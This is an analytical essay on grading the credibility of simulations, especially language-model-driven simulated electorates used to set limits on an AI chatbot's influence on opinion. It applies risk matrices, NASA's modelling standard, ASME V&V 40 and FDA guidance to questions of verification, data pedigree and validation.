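NASA's grid resembles the tables that many organisations use to rank hazards by frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such tables can rate the smaller risk higher. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the weekly spill gets a higher rating for severity, so it ranks as the greater risk. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

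The same thing can happen on NASA's grid. Suppose influence is the percentage chance that an error in the simulation leads to a wrong decision, consequence is the resulting harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and each scale has five equal bands. One simulation has an influence of 41 (moderate) and a consequence of 21 (minor). Its cell is yellow, and its expected harm is 0.41 × 21, or about 9. Another has an influence of 39 (minor) and a consequence of 59 (moderate). Its expected harm is 0.39 × 59, or about 23, which is more than twice as high, but its cell is green, so it needs less evidence.

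NASA doesn't define influence as a probability or divide the scales this way, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible. On the same assumptions, the expected harm is at most 24 in a green cell and at least 32 in a red one, so every reversal involves a yellow cell.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that this is the minimum Cox asks of a grid. Cox also requires that a small increase in both ratings not turn green directly into red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as a grid allows. The whole left column and bottom row must therefore be green, and the column and row next to them can't contain red. NASA's grid departs from this pattern in one cell, where a catastrophic consequence with negligible influence is yellow. That looks like a reasonable precaution when lives are at stake.

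Cox's most serious criticism is that a grid can do worse than guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose frequency and severity, each between 0 and 1, always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two grid splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 gets a medium rating with a product of 0.035, while one with 0.375 for each gets a low rating with a product of 0.14. Every medium hazard on this grid has a smaller product than every low one.

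Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the grid still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers found a reversal only after adding artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. They also confirmed another of Cox's complaints, that a single rating can cover very different risks. The largest "low" risk was about a thousand times the smallest. They advised using grids to inform decisions but not to drive them.

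That second complaint is probably the more important one for social simulations. The gravest effects on a society tend to be those that nobody has observed, so the consequence of error and the weight given to the simulation are likely to be high together. This is the opposite of the pattern that makes grids worse than guessing, but it will put most simulations used to set thresholds in the red corner, so the colour won't help a regulator decide which to examine first.

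Krisper would abandon grids and estimate risks with ranges and probability distributions. This works well for fuel leaks, but for a manipulated election someone would still have to guess the distribution, although others could inspect the guess. Practitioners have defended grids on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that the discussion a grid prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Glen Alleman, commenting on the Eight to Late post, wrote that a crewed spaceflight programme defines all five levels of each scale in specific engineering terms before a board places any risk on the grid. Stating the levels in percentage points would make a scale for elections similarly specific.

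The colours in a risk matrix can distort decisions even when the levels are clear. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. The Winton Centre, a research group at Cambridge, reports that people using a common kind of matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. They also preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

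A developer could exploit that preference. When the consequence of error is moderate, credible results from a second simulation lower the first one's influence from controlling to significant, which moves the risk from a red cell to a yellow one. The project's managers may then waive some of the requirements, although nobody has collected new data on the real society.

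## Turning a risk grade into required levels of evidence

A red cell on NASA's grid means a simulation needs a lot of evidence, but the colour doesn't specify which kinds or how much of each. Assessors therefore split the evidence into credibility factors, such as verification and validation, and set a required level for each. NASA and ASME do this differently, and neither has a formula that turns the risk grade into levels.

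### NASA's eleven factors

NASA has five factors for how a team built a model and six for how someone used it:

| Stage | Factor | What the assessor has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Data pedigree | Whether the data behind the model are good enough and traceable |
| Building | Verification | Whether the program matches its design |
| Building | Validation | How well the results match the comparator, and how close the comparator is to the real system |
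| Building | Technical review | Who reviewed the work, how formally and how independently |
| Building | Process and product management | How well the team controlled its work and its versions |
| Using | Use assessment | How well the proposed use fits the permissible use and earlier uses |
| Using | Input pedigree | Whether the data fed into these runs are good enough and traceable |
| Using | Uncertainty characterization | How well the team has described the uncertainty in the results |
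| Using | Results robustness | How thoroughly the team knows which inputs change the results |
| Using | Technical review | As for building, but for the runs and their analysis |
| Using | Process and product management | As for building, but for the runs and their analysis |

The two groups are separate because some teams only build models and others only use them. A university could release a simulation with five grades for how it was built, and each regulator that ran it would add six more.

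Every factor has five levels, from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the most rigorous. A model reaches a level only by meeting all its conditions. For process management, level 1 requires informal records of roles, product requirements and versions. Level 2 requires formal, approved documents and formal version control. At level 3 the team also measures whether it follows its process, and at level 4 it uses measurements and user feedback to improve. A team with approved roles and requirements stays at level 1 if it tracks versions in a shared notebook.

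When a team builds a model with general-purpose software, NASA wants assessors to consider both the software and the model, and warns that the software sometimes gets too little attention. For a simulated population built on AgentSociety, the grades would have to cover the platform, the language model, and the society the team set up.

NASA also advises against combining the grades or comparing one factor with another. Its sample charts show each grade next to the level required for that factor, so a decision-maker can see every shortfall separately.

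### The overall score that NASA dropped

The 2008 version of the standard had an overall score. Babula, Bertch and colleagues describe in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* how assessors scored eight factors, including staff qualifications, and combined the scores. Early drafts used a weighted average. During the final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board applied the weakest-link principle and replaced the average with the lowest of the eight scores.

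Suppose a team writes clean code, documents everything and earns a 3 on seven factors, but scores 0 on the eighth, validation, because it never compared its simulated people with real ones. The unweighted average of 2.6 looks respectable, so a regulator is more likely to notice the missing validation if the team reports its lowest score.

Using the lowest grade as the overall score has its own drawbacks. A simulation with eight zeros would also score 0, and the first team could raise its other seven grades to 4 without changing its overall score. The method also treats a 2 for verification as equal to a 2 for staff qualifications, although the numbers only rank levels within each factor.

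Peer review could also distort the score. In 2008 it counted toward five factors, with a weight of up to 0.3 in each, so a factor with no evidence but a top-rated review could score 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Peer review is now scored under separate factors.

The 2024 version has no overall score. NASA says it doesn't combine the grades because the factors are largely independent, but that can't be the whole explanation, since it described the 2008 factors in almost the same words and still combined them. A better reason to keep the grades separate is that decisions differ in what they need. No single score suits both a regulator setting a threshold, who needs substantial validation, and a research team choosing its next experiment, which can manage without it.

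### How V&V 40 grades evidence

ASME's V&V 40 has 13 factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists in a table. Most of them have a counterpart in the referendum simulation:

| Part of the evidence | V&V 40 factors | Example for the referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Numerical code verification; software quality assurance | Does the program give the known answer for the circle of ten? |
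| Calculation | Discretization error; numerical solver error; use error | Does the result change if people talk in daily steps instead of weekly ones? |
| Model | Model form; model inputs | Are the switching rule and its settings right? |
| Comparator | Test samples; test conditions | Whom did the pollsters survey, and during what kind of campaign? |
| Assessment | Equivalency of input parameters; output comparison | Did real and simulated people meet the same chatbot, and how closely do their opinions match? |
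| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest; relevance of the validation to the context of use | Does evidence about forwarding messages tell us anything about changing votes? |

Solver error is the main exception. It arises when a program solves equations approximately, so it has little meaning for a simulation made of simple rules.

NASA supplies its level definitions ready-made. Under V&V 40, the assessor writes a gradation for each factor, which is a list of options in order of rigour, and chooses one as the goal. Draft slides from the ASME subcommittee include a gradation for comparing outputs. Applied to the referendum simulation and a set of opinion polls, its four options would be:

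1. Plot the simulated and polled opinions together and look at them.
2. Calculate the differences between them.
3. Calculate the differences and allow for the uncertainty in either the polls or the simulation.
4. Allow for the uncertainty in both, and report the error of the comparison itself.

The slides' gradation for sensitivity has three options: no analysis, analysis of the inputs the team expects to matter, and analysis of every input across its full range. "Option 3" is the highest option on this list but the second highest on another, which is another reason not to average.

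In April 2012, the subcommittee was working with a single five-level scale. It described evidence as unsophisticated, moderately sophisticated or sophisticated, and matched these descriptions to low, moderate and high risk. By February 2014 it had 12 factors, each with gradations from low to high credibility. These gradations are more precise, but assessors have to match them to the risk themselves.

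*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) sets out a third scheme. It has four levels of maturity for each of six elements: geometry, physics and materials, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty with sensitivity. For a simulated society, the closest equivalent of geometry would be the network of who talks to whom. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, report that Sandia National Laboratories uses the scheme mainly for simulations of nuclear weapons. They call it an "expert elicitation tool", meaning an orderly way to collect specialists' judgements. Users can set target levels to suit the intended application and direct money and effort to the largest gaps.

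### One flow model for two heart devices

A published application of V&V 40 shows how goals change with risk when the model stays the same. The model predicts blood flow through a generic centrifugal pump, and the concern is hemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells by forces inside the pump. Goodin and Taskin (2026) explain in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* that engineers typically estimate this damage from the shear stress on the blood and how long the blood is exposed to it.

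Surgeons might use such a pump for a few hours during a heart operation, or implant one as a ventricular assist device to support a failing heart for months or decades. In both cases the question is whether the pump damages too much blood. A wrong answer does more harm with the implanted device, so the model needs more rigorous verification and validation there, including comparison with laboratory tests.

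For example, a team might aim for option 2 on the four-option list for comparing outputs with the operating-theatre pump, and option 4 with the implant. For the implant, it would also have to test a wider range of conditions, because the patient sleeps, walks and climbs stairs. Goodin and Taskin give a typical design point of 4 litres a minute against a pressure of 100 mmHg, but the device must also work acceptably from about 1 to 7 litres a minute and from 30 to 150 mmHg. A close match at the design point might be enough for the operating-theatre pump, but it would leave most of the implant's working range untested.

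The team can reuse its code tests because the program hasn't changed. Similarly, if a developer used one simulation to plan a week-long chatbot pilot and then to justify a national release, the code tests would still count, but the comparison with a few hundred pilot users wouldn't be enough to support the release.

### Setting the required levels

In all three schemes, people choose the required levels by judgement. Under NASA's standard, each project records its own required levels, and the Technical Authority must ensure they are appropriate. NASA notes that a requirement to record an activity doesn't make the activity compulsory. In principle, a simulation in a red cell could therefore comply with the standard and still score 0 for validation, if the project set no higher requirement and recorded the result openly.

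V&V 40 bases the choice of goals on model risk but similarly leaves the user to determine how much rigour is necessary, according to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* shows how this works for a model of blood flow in a heart with an assist device. The modellers chose a goal for each factor in advance, gave their reasons and later compared each goal with the score they achieved.

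Choosing a goal in advance stops a team from lowering it after a disappointing test, but not from setting a low goal at the start. Reviewers of a new heart pump can partly guard against this by comparing its goals with those for earlier pumps and asking why any are lower. Nobody has a comparable set of past cases for simulations used to set AI influence thresholds. Developers and regulators would need either an agreed table that matches risk grades to required levels of evidence, or a public record of decisions that they could use to build one.

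A table based on NASA's factors might look like this. The levels are illustrative:

| Factor | Green cell | Yellow cell | Red cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree, input pedigree and verification | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Validation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Use assessment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty and robustness | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical review, for building and for use | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Process management, for building and for use | 1 | 2 | 2 |

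Each required level is a policy choice, and changing it by one could decide whether a regulator may use the simulation at all. For validation, level 2 allows data from a sufficiently similar system, so the regulator could rely on surveys about an earlier chatbot. Level 3 requires data on the real system in a representative environment, which might mean observing the new chatbot during a local election. Level 4 requires data from the real operating environment, which for a national referendum would rule out using the simulation before the chatbot's release.

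The first use of any simulation can score no higher than 1 for use assessment, so requiring a 2 would mean regulators have to gain experience with the simulation on less serious decisions before using it to set a threshold. The table has a 4 for review because at that level outsiders have to reproduce the findings instead of relying on the developer.

Some of these levels are much easier for a developer to reach than others. With more computing time, a developer can do more sensitivity runs, but can't produce a local election to validate the model against. NASA's advice against combining grades matters here because a combined grade would let a developer use a 4 for robustness to make up for a 1 for validation.

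Building a record of decisions would take longer than writing a table, and the first few cases would have too much influence. If a company with a product to sell chose the first goals, later applicants would cite them. An agreed table is therefore the safer starting point, and regulators could revise it as cases accumulate.

### Do high grades mean accurate predictions?

One objection to all these schemes is that they reward hard work whether or not the model is right. Their designers partly concede this. Sandia National Laboratories notes that its maturity model doesn't assess whether predictions are accurate enough for the application. Babula and colleagues wrote that NASA's 2008 scale "does not purport to measure credibility". It graded the results and the rigour of the work behind them, and decision-makers were meant to weigh those grades alongside the best estimate, its uncertainty and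 any caveats.

Their own example also partly supports the objection. They graded a vibration model for the James Webb Space Telescope several years before launch, assuming all the planned tests and reviews would go well. A team at NASA's Goddard centre was running its own models to check the contractor's work. Because Goddard also managed the telescope project, this counted as an internal review, and the review of verification scored 2. It would have scored 4 if another NASA centre had done the same work. That independence would be a good reason to trust the check more, but it wouldn't make the model more accurate.

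FDA found something similar when it compared different groups' simulations of one benchmark blood pump with laboratory measurements. The pressure predictions varied widely, and those from finer meshes, which divide the fluid into smaller cells, were not obviously better. But simulations that followed the flow over time, which takes more effort, generally matched the measured velocities around the rotor better than those that assumed a steady flow.

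Assessors can judge accuracy as part of the validation factor, which answers the objection. NASA requires a project to record what counts as a "favorable comparison" between model and comparator, and a model needs such a comparison to score 2 or more for validation. In V&V 40, the assessor can set a maximum error for the output comparison. The heart-flow modellers found an apparent mismatch with their experiment when the device was off and when it ran at 11,000 revolutions a minute. A careful comparison like theirs deserves credit for rigour, but if the assessor had set a maximum error, the result could still count against the model.

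This reply works only if the criterion is strict. NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the comparator overlap. Suppose a survey finds a shift in opinion of 0.7 to 1.3 points and the simulation gives 1 to 7 points. The ranges overlap, but the simulation's range is too wide to help set a limit of 2 points. The criterion therefore also needs a maximum width for the simulation's range.

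*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes choosing the allowable error by comparing the model's error with the gap between its prediction and the threshold for harm. In the paper's example, the model predicts the stress on blood flowing through a nozzle, and the threshold is the stress at which blood cells break. If a simulation predicts that a chatbot will shift opinion by 0.8 points and the limit is 2, an error of 0.4 points doesn't affect the decision. If it predicts 1.7 points, the same error could mean that the true shift is above the limit.

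The method doesn't work for a regulator who uses the simulation to set the threshold, because the threshold is the individual effect at which the predicted shift equals the limit, so the gap between the predicted shift and the limit is always zero. The regulator has to decide instead how far the true shift may exceed the limit. If the limit is 2 points and the regulator could tolerate 2.5, the true *k* can be at most 1.25 times the simulated one, so the simulation may underestimate *k* by no more than a fifth. This gives modellers a target, but both the limit and the tolerance are political choices.

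### Whether assessors agree

A required level of 3 is of little use if one assessor gives a simulation a 3 and another gives it a 1. NASA chose its factors partly because it believed assessors could grade them objectively, but Babula and colleagues found that applying the 2008 scale to a real project involved "shades of gray".

There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers agree, and what there is isn't encouraging. IMAG wiki's *2018-2019 Mid-Term Credibility Plan Review* records how two reviewers judged the same plan for a biomedical model against a different scheme, Ten Simple Rules. On the use of appropriate data, one reviewer marked the plan sufficient and the other insufficient. Their ratings were reversed on evaluating the model within its context. The first complained that the plan didn't discuss uncertainty or sensitivity analysis, while the second thought that evaluation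 took up most of the text. On defining the context, listing limitations and controlling versions, one reviewer answered "insufficient" and the other "N/A".

They agreed on none of these five rules. This was a single plan, and the rules as listed are only a few words long, so NASA's fuller definitions may produce more agreement. But those definitions also depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "significant", which two assessors could easily read differently. For robustness, NASA suggests that "few" parameters means less than 20% of them, "many" means 20 to 50%, and "most" means more than half. Whoever writes a table for social simulations could set similar numbers for other factors.

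They could also test the definitions before adopting them, by having several assessors grade the same simulations separately and publishing the results. If assessors often differ by a whole level, the wording needs more work. Until this trial is done, a regulator could appoint two assessors, at least one with no ties to the developer, and use the lower grade when the two disagree.

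## Checking the program and tracing its data when language models play the people

Verification and data pedigree are the factors that change most when a builder replaces written rules with a language model. The part of the program that determines whether a simulated voter changes sides is then a file of billions of numbers, which another company usually made from text it hasn't disclosed.

### What the levels require of written rules

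Verification in NASA's standard covers both the code and the calculation. Programmers check the code with unit tests, which examine one part at a time, and regression tests, which show whether older parts still work after a change to the program, its libraries, the operating system or the computer. They check the calculation by looking for numerical errors and human mistakes. A common method is to have the program copy every input into a log file, which someone compares with the intended inputs.

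The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative:

| Verification level | Requirement | Rule-based referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informal checks, with some record that they worked | The programmer runs the circle of ten, gets the expected count after each round and keeps a note |
| 2 | Documented tests of every component and every link between components; most important errors within set limits | A written plan tests friends, rival campaigns and suspicion, separately and together |
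| 3 | Rigorous tests of the same things; all important errors within limits | Another programmer rebuilds the simulation from the written design and gets the same results |
| 4 | Reliable tests of the same things; all errors within limits | The team also plants faults in the code to see whether its tests catch them |

Data pedigree is the traceable record of where the data behind the model came from and how they changed on the way:

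| Pedigree level | Requirement | Rule-based referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team knows some of the data, and the sources of all significant data, from informal records | A spreadsheet names the survey behind the number of friends and the experiment behind the switching rule |
| 2 | The team can trace most data to formal documents and has at least estimated every uncertainty | Each setting has a cited source and a range, such as 8 to 14 friends |
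| 3 | The team can trace all data to a sufficiently representative source, and the significant data are accurate enough | The settings come from voters in a similar country, with small margins of error on those that affect *k* most |
| 4 | The team can trace all data to the real system, and all are accurate enough | Every setting comes from this country's voters |

NASA's summary table asks for only "some" data at pedigree level 2, but the full definition says "most".

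A careful team could get a rule-based simulation to level 3 for verification. Pedigree is harder because the switching rule may have no source except the modeller's judgement. NASA's handbook accepts an expert as a source of data, but ranks experts just above having no source.

### Does NASA's standard cover a language model?

According to NASA's 2026 handbook, the standard should apply in most cases where AI predicts how the real system will respond, or plays a significant part in producing that prediction. It may be less applicable to AI that only supports the modellers' work, such as chatbots, image generators and note-takers.

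By this test, the standard applies more to a language model when it plays voters than when a programmer uses it to draft the user guide, because its replies as voters produce the predicted result.

What the AI does is a better guide to whether a simulated population has to meet the standard than a remark in the handbook that seems to exempt generative AI. NASA warns that many commercial tools learn from what users type, which makes them unsuitable for data that aren't already public. It adds that "as of 2024" the warning mostly concerns generative AI tools "outside of the scope of this Handbook". A builder could quote those words to argue that no simulated population has to meet the standard, but they come from an aside about confidential data.

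The remark helps explain why the handbook's advice fits simulated populations poorly. NASA calls the selection and care of data perhaps the most significant part of the evidence for an AI model. It suggests showing that there were enough training data to fit every parameter, that the data covered abnormal as well as normal conditions, that someone checked them for coincidental patterns, and that they weren't "too clean" to prepare the model for messy inputs. Someone who downloads a general-purpose language model can supply almost none of this evidence, whereas an engineer who trained a small network on 10,000 runs of a wing simulation could supply all of it.

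### Verifying behaviour that nobody specified

In the circle of ten, a tester can calculate the right answer from the rule before running the program. When a language model plays the people, the design specifies only that the program should send it a description and a memory and act on the reply. Any reply satisfies that design, so the most important part of the simulation passes verification automatically, and the result is uninformative.

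The builder can still test the rest of the program. One way is to replace the language model with a simple rule, such as "switch if one neighbour supports the measure", and run the circle of ten again. If the count doesn't go from one to three to five, the fault is in how the program connects people, passes on their memories or interprets their replies.

The builder can also write requirements for the replies themselves. Some can be tested without data about real people. For example, an agent shouldn't mention a conversation it never had, or change sides because the program listed its friends in a different order. But a requirement that 30% to 40% of undecided voters switch after one conversation is a claim about real people, so testing it properly is validation.

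With a stand-in and documented requirements, a simulated population could reach level 2 for verification. Level 3 seems out of reach for now because it requires all important errors to be within limits, and nobody has a full list of the ways a language model can portray a voter inaccurately.

A language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list. Rule-based simulations also use chance, but a modeller who saves the random seed can repeat a run exactly. Someone running a language model on one machine may be able to fix the seed too, but a hosted service may not allow this.

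Always taking the most likely word makes runs more repeatable but distorts the result. If the language model gives an opponent of the measure a 60% chance of staying opposed and a 40% chance of switching, about four in ten such people will switch under random draws, but none will if the most likely answer is always taken.

It is better to keep the randomness and repeat the question many times. Estimating a 40% switching rate to within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 2,300 replies. Suppose each convert talks to two new opponents, and each of them switches with probability 0.4. One convert then produces 0.8 more on average, who produce 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 converts, including the first. At a switching rate of 38% the total is about 4.2, and at 42% it is about 6.3, so *k* varies by about half across a margin of error that would hardly matter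 in a survey.

A language model may reply differently to "You are a nurse who opposes the measure" and "Predict what a nurse who opposes the measure would do", even though both describe the same person. The builder should treat prompts as part of the program, keep every version, and log each prompt exactly as the model received it. The builder can then use the log to find, for instance, that the program cut an agent's oldest memories to save space and so deleted the agent's reason for distrusting the chatbot.

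The builder should also write several equivalent wordings before seeing any results and run them all. If *k* is 1.2 with one wording and 3.5 with another, a limit of 2 points gives a threshold of 1.7 points with the first and 0.6 points with the second. For level 2, the team could decide in advance how far *k* may move between wordings. Auditing the prompts and design of a whole simulation takes more work than this comparison.

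### When the provider changes the language model

A company that hosts a language model can alter the model without renaming it. The simulation's code stays the same, so its builder may not notice. In NASA's terms, this is a change to the environment in which the program runs, and it calls for new regression tests.

A builder who can't prevent such changes can put the same questions to the language model every week and compare the answers. But with only 200 replies each time, a standard statistical test would miss a rise in the switching rate from 40% to 46% about three times in four, even though that rise would increase *k* from 5 to 12.5 in the example with two new opponents for each convert. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2 percentage points, the builder would need about 9,500 replies each time.

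Downloading the weights, the numbers that determine how the language model behaves, is a much better solution. The builder can store them with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. Fixed weights make level 2 for verification realistic. A hosted language model may change at any time, so the version that passed the tests may not be the one that produced the result, and anything above level 1 would be hard to defend.

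Fixed weights also let other people check the work later. NASA's life cycle for a model ends with storing it so that others can retrieve it. A threshold might stay in force for years, and if the provider withdraws the language model behind it, a company that disputes the threshold can't rerun the simulation.

### Unknown training data

Fixing a language model's weights doesn't show what data it was trained on. NASA points out that even "open" AI models are often only open-weight, so people can inspect and modify them but can't see their training data. It warns that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

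For a simulated electorate, the missing information includes how much text came from the country in question, how much of it non-voters wrote, and how later training made the language model polite. Any of these could affect how readily the simulated people change their minds, so the training data are significant. Even level 1 for pedigree requires the team to know the sources of all significant data. If the team doesn't know the sources of the training data, the grade is 0, however well the builder has documented everything else.

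NASA accepts another model as a source of data, so a builder might cite the language model itself as the source. But NASA also recommends applying the standard to each component model before the combined one, so the question about training data still arises when the language model is assessed.

Choosing a language model whose developer has published its training data gets the simulation to level 1. Level 2 requires an estimate of the uncertainty in all the data. For a survey of friendships, the estimate is a margin of error, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a novel or an argument on a web forum.

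### When the test answers are in the training data

NASA wants validation data to be independent of training data. Suppose a builder tests a simulated population on Britain's 2016 referendum. The language model has almost certainly processed thousands of articles about the result, so its simulated voters could reproduce it even if they respond to persuasion very differently from real voters. A rule-based simulation with six settings can't memorise news coverage, though its builder can still tune it to match a past result.

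If the training data are public, the builder can search them for the test results. Otherwise, the builder can ask the language model for the results directly. A correct answer is strong evidence of contamination, but a wrong one doesn't rule it out, because the results may still affect its replies to other questions.

The best remedy is to test the simulation on data that people produced after the model's training ended, with the model's weights frozen since and no access to web search. Even this test can be too easy. If support stood at 52% in the last polls before training ended and 53% three months later, a simulation that repeats the old figure is off by only 1 point. The builder should test whether the simulation predicts the change better than a forecast of no change would.

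Clean data of this kind remove one obstacle to a good validation grade, though the simulation still has to match them. They don't improve pedigree, because the language model's training data remain unknown.

### FDA's draft guidance on AI models

FDA has gone further than NASA in setting out what a developer should disclose about an AI model. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps. The first three, which FDA based on V&V 40, are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess model risk. The other four are to plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, record the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate. The planning step includes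 choosing the evidence, setting goals and justifying them, which are separate steps in FDA's procedure for medical devices.

Two invented examples illustrate the early steps. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The AI model alone would make that choice and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and model risk are all high. For Drug B, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the AI model's influence is low and its model risk is medium.

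A regulator that takes *k* from a simulation alone is in the same position as Drug A's developer. Both examples stop at step 3 because, FDA explains, the right evidence depends on details that hypothetical cases can't capture. Developers therefore have no worked example of how much evidence is enough.

The draft is more specific about data, which developers should separate into three sets: training data to build the AI model, tuning data to choose between versions of it, and test data to measure its final performance. Many AI developers call the tuning set "validation data", a usage that FDA avoids. A builder who rewords prompts until the simulation matches a poll has used that poll for tuning, even if the poll was taken after the language model was trained. The builder then needs a different poll for the test.

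FDA says training and tuning data should be relevant and reliable, which includes being traceable. Test data should meet the same standard and be independent, for example by coming from a different clinical trial, and developers should explain and justify any overlap. FDA also asks whether developers started from a pre-trained model and, if so, what data went into it. Most builders of simulated populations start from a pre-trained model, and many couldn't say what data it was trained on. FDA may ask for very little detail about some low-risk models and for everything on the list, or more, about high-risk ones.

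FDA also expects a company that keeps using an AI model to monitor its performance, decide in advance what would trigger a retest, and repeat parts of the credibility plan after a significant change. Performance can decline when new inputs differ from the training data, a problem FDA calls data drift. Fixed weights protect a simulated population from unannounced updates but not from drift. For example, voters may become warier of chatbots after a scandal, while the language model still simulates voters who never heard of it. A regulator that reuses the simulation for each new chatbot will have to update the language model periodically and repeat the tests.

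The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalisation. In January, FDA (2026) had published ten shared principles on AI in drug development with the European Medicines Agency. But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had since left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told the publication that it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency.

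### Which factor limits the grade

Data pedigree is likely to set the ceiling for a simulated population. Assuming careful work on everything else, the best realistic grades might be:

| Language model | Verification | Data pedigree |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by a provider that may change it | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed weights, undisclosed training data | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed weights, published training data | 2 | 1 |

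The illustrative requirements for a red cell include a score of 3 on both factors, so none of these would qualify as the basis for a threshold. A simulation whose language model has undisclosed training data would fail even in a green cell, which requires a 1. That is too strict for a research team choosing its next experiment, and an assessor could reasonably waive the pedigree requirement in that case.

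When simulated people have repeatedly matched new surveys on the same kind of question, those results should count for more than where the language model's training data came from. But a regulator setting a threshold for an unreleased chatbot has no surveys of its effects on society. The regulator has to rely on reasons to think that the language model playing the people responds to new forms of persuasion as people do, and such reasons are hard to give without knowing what the model was trained on.

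The builder also can't raise the pedigree grade by recording how often the language model's agents switch sides and writing those rates into a rule-based simulation. A readable rule would help verification, but NASA notes that a simplified copy of a model takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the original. For a higher grade, the rates have to come from experiments on people. The language model could still write the simulated conversations, provided that the wording doesn't affect who changes sides. The simulation would then be traceable, but the builder would once again have to work out how people change their minds.

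## Comparing simulated populations with real ones

Validation is meant to reveal whether a simulation misrepresents how people behave, which can happen even when its code is correct and its data are traceable. The validation grade depends on which people researchers observed, under what conditions, and which of their results matched the simulation's.

### NASA's validation levels

The examples in the last column are illustrative:

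| Level | Comparator | Conditions covered | Results that match | Referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its real operating environment | The whole operating range | All | Many national campaigns with the chatbot on general release |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All the important ones | The same chatbot in varied local elections |
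| 2 | A representative system | Some points within the range | At least some of the important ones | An earlier chatbot in a similar country |
| 1 | None required | None required | None required | Reviewers accept the question and the design |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | | | |

At levels 2 to 4, NASA also accepts a comparison with a more faithful model, if that model has itself reached the same level. A builder could check a quick rule-based simulation against a slow simulated population, but only once the simulated population has matched real data, because richer dialogue doesn't make it more faithful.

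NASA allows no grade above Level 1 until the problem is clear and the design is correct and addresses it well enough. For example, a simulation that leaves out rival campaigns stays at Level 0, even if it matches the polls from a month in which nobody campaigned, until its builder adds rival campaigns or gives a good reason for omitting them. In a simulated population, the design also assumes that a language model's replies can stand in for a person's decisions. The builder has to defend that assumption before any match with a survey counts.

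NASA defines a validation point as a set of conditions in which the model and its comparator agree. The domain of validation is the region enclosing these points, and each output can have its own domain. A simulation might match the number of people who hear a chatbot's argument in ten towns, but match the number who change their minds in only two. The grade for the amplification factor, *k*, then has to be based on those two towns.

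### FDA's categories of evidence

While NASA grades how strong a comparison is, FDA sorts evidence by kind:

1. Code verification
2. Calibration, or how well the model fits the data used to tune it
3. Validation against bench tests
4. Validation against individual animals or patients ("in vivo")
5. Validation against statistics from a population
6. Emergent behaviour
7. Plausibility
8. Checks of numerical error and uncertainty in the runs made for the decision itself

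At the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan stressed that the category numbers don't rank the evidence. FDA recommends that a submission include code verification, an estimate of numerical error, and either validation (categories 3 to 5) or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour (categories 2, 6 or 7). A company could therefore submit a model with no validation in the strict sense, though FDA might well find that inadequate for a risky decision. Population statistics, emergent behaviour and plausibility are the categories closest to what social simulations can offer.

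**Population-level comparison** doesn't require a real counterpart for each simulated person. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) traces different mismatches between simulated and real populations to different faults. A wrong average may mean the model is wrong or one of the samples is too small. Too little variation is common, and often means the simulated patients are too alike. Such a group might still help to design a trial but not to replace one. Too much variation can arise when the builder draws each characteristic separately, creating impossible combinations. In a simulated electorate, these might include 90-year-olds with newborn babies.

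A simulation can also match the real population on every average but miss how characteristics are correlated. Suppose half of all adults use a chatbot that shifts its users' votes by 4 points, and that 50% of users vote but 70% of non-users do. Users then make up about 42% of voters, and the election result shifts by 1.7 points. A simulation that gives everyone the overall turnout of 60% would predict a shift of 2 points.

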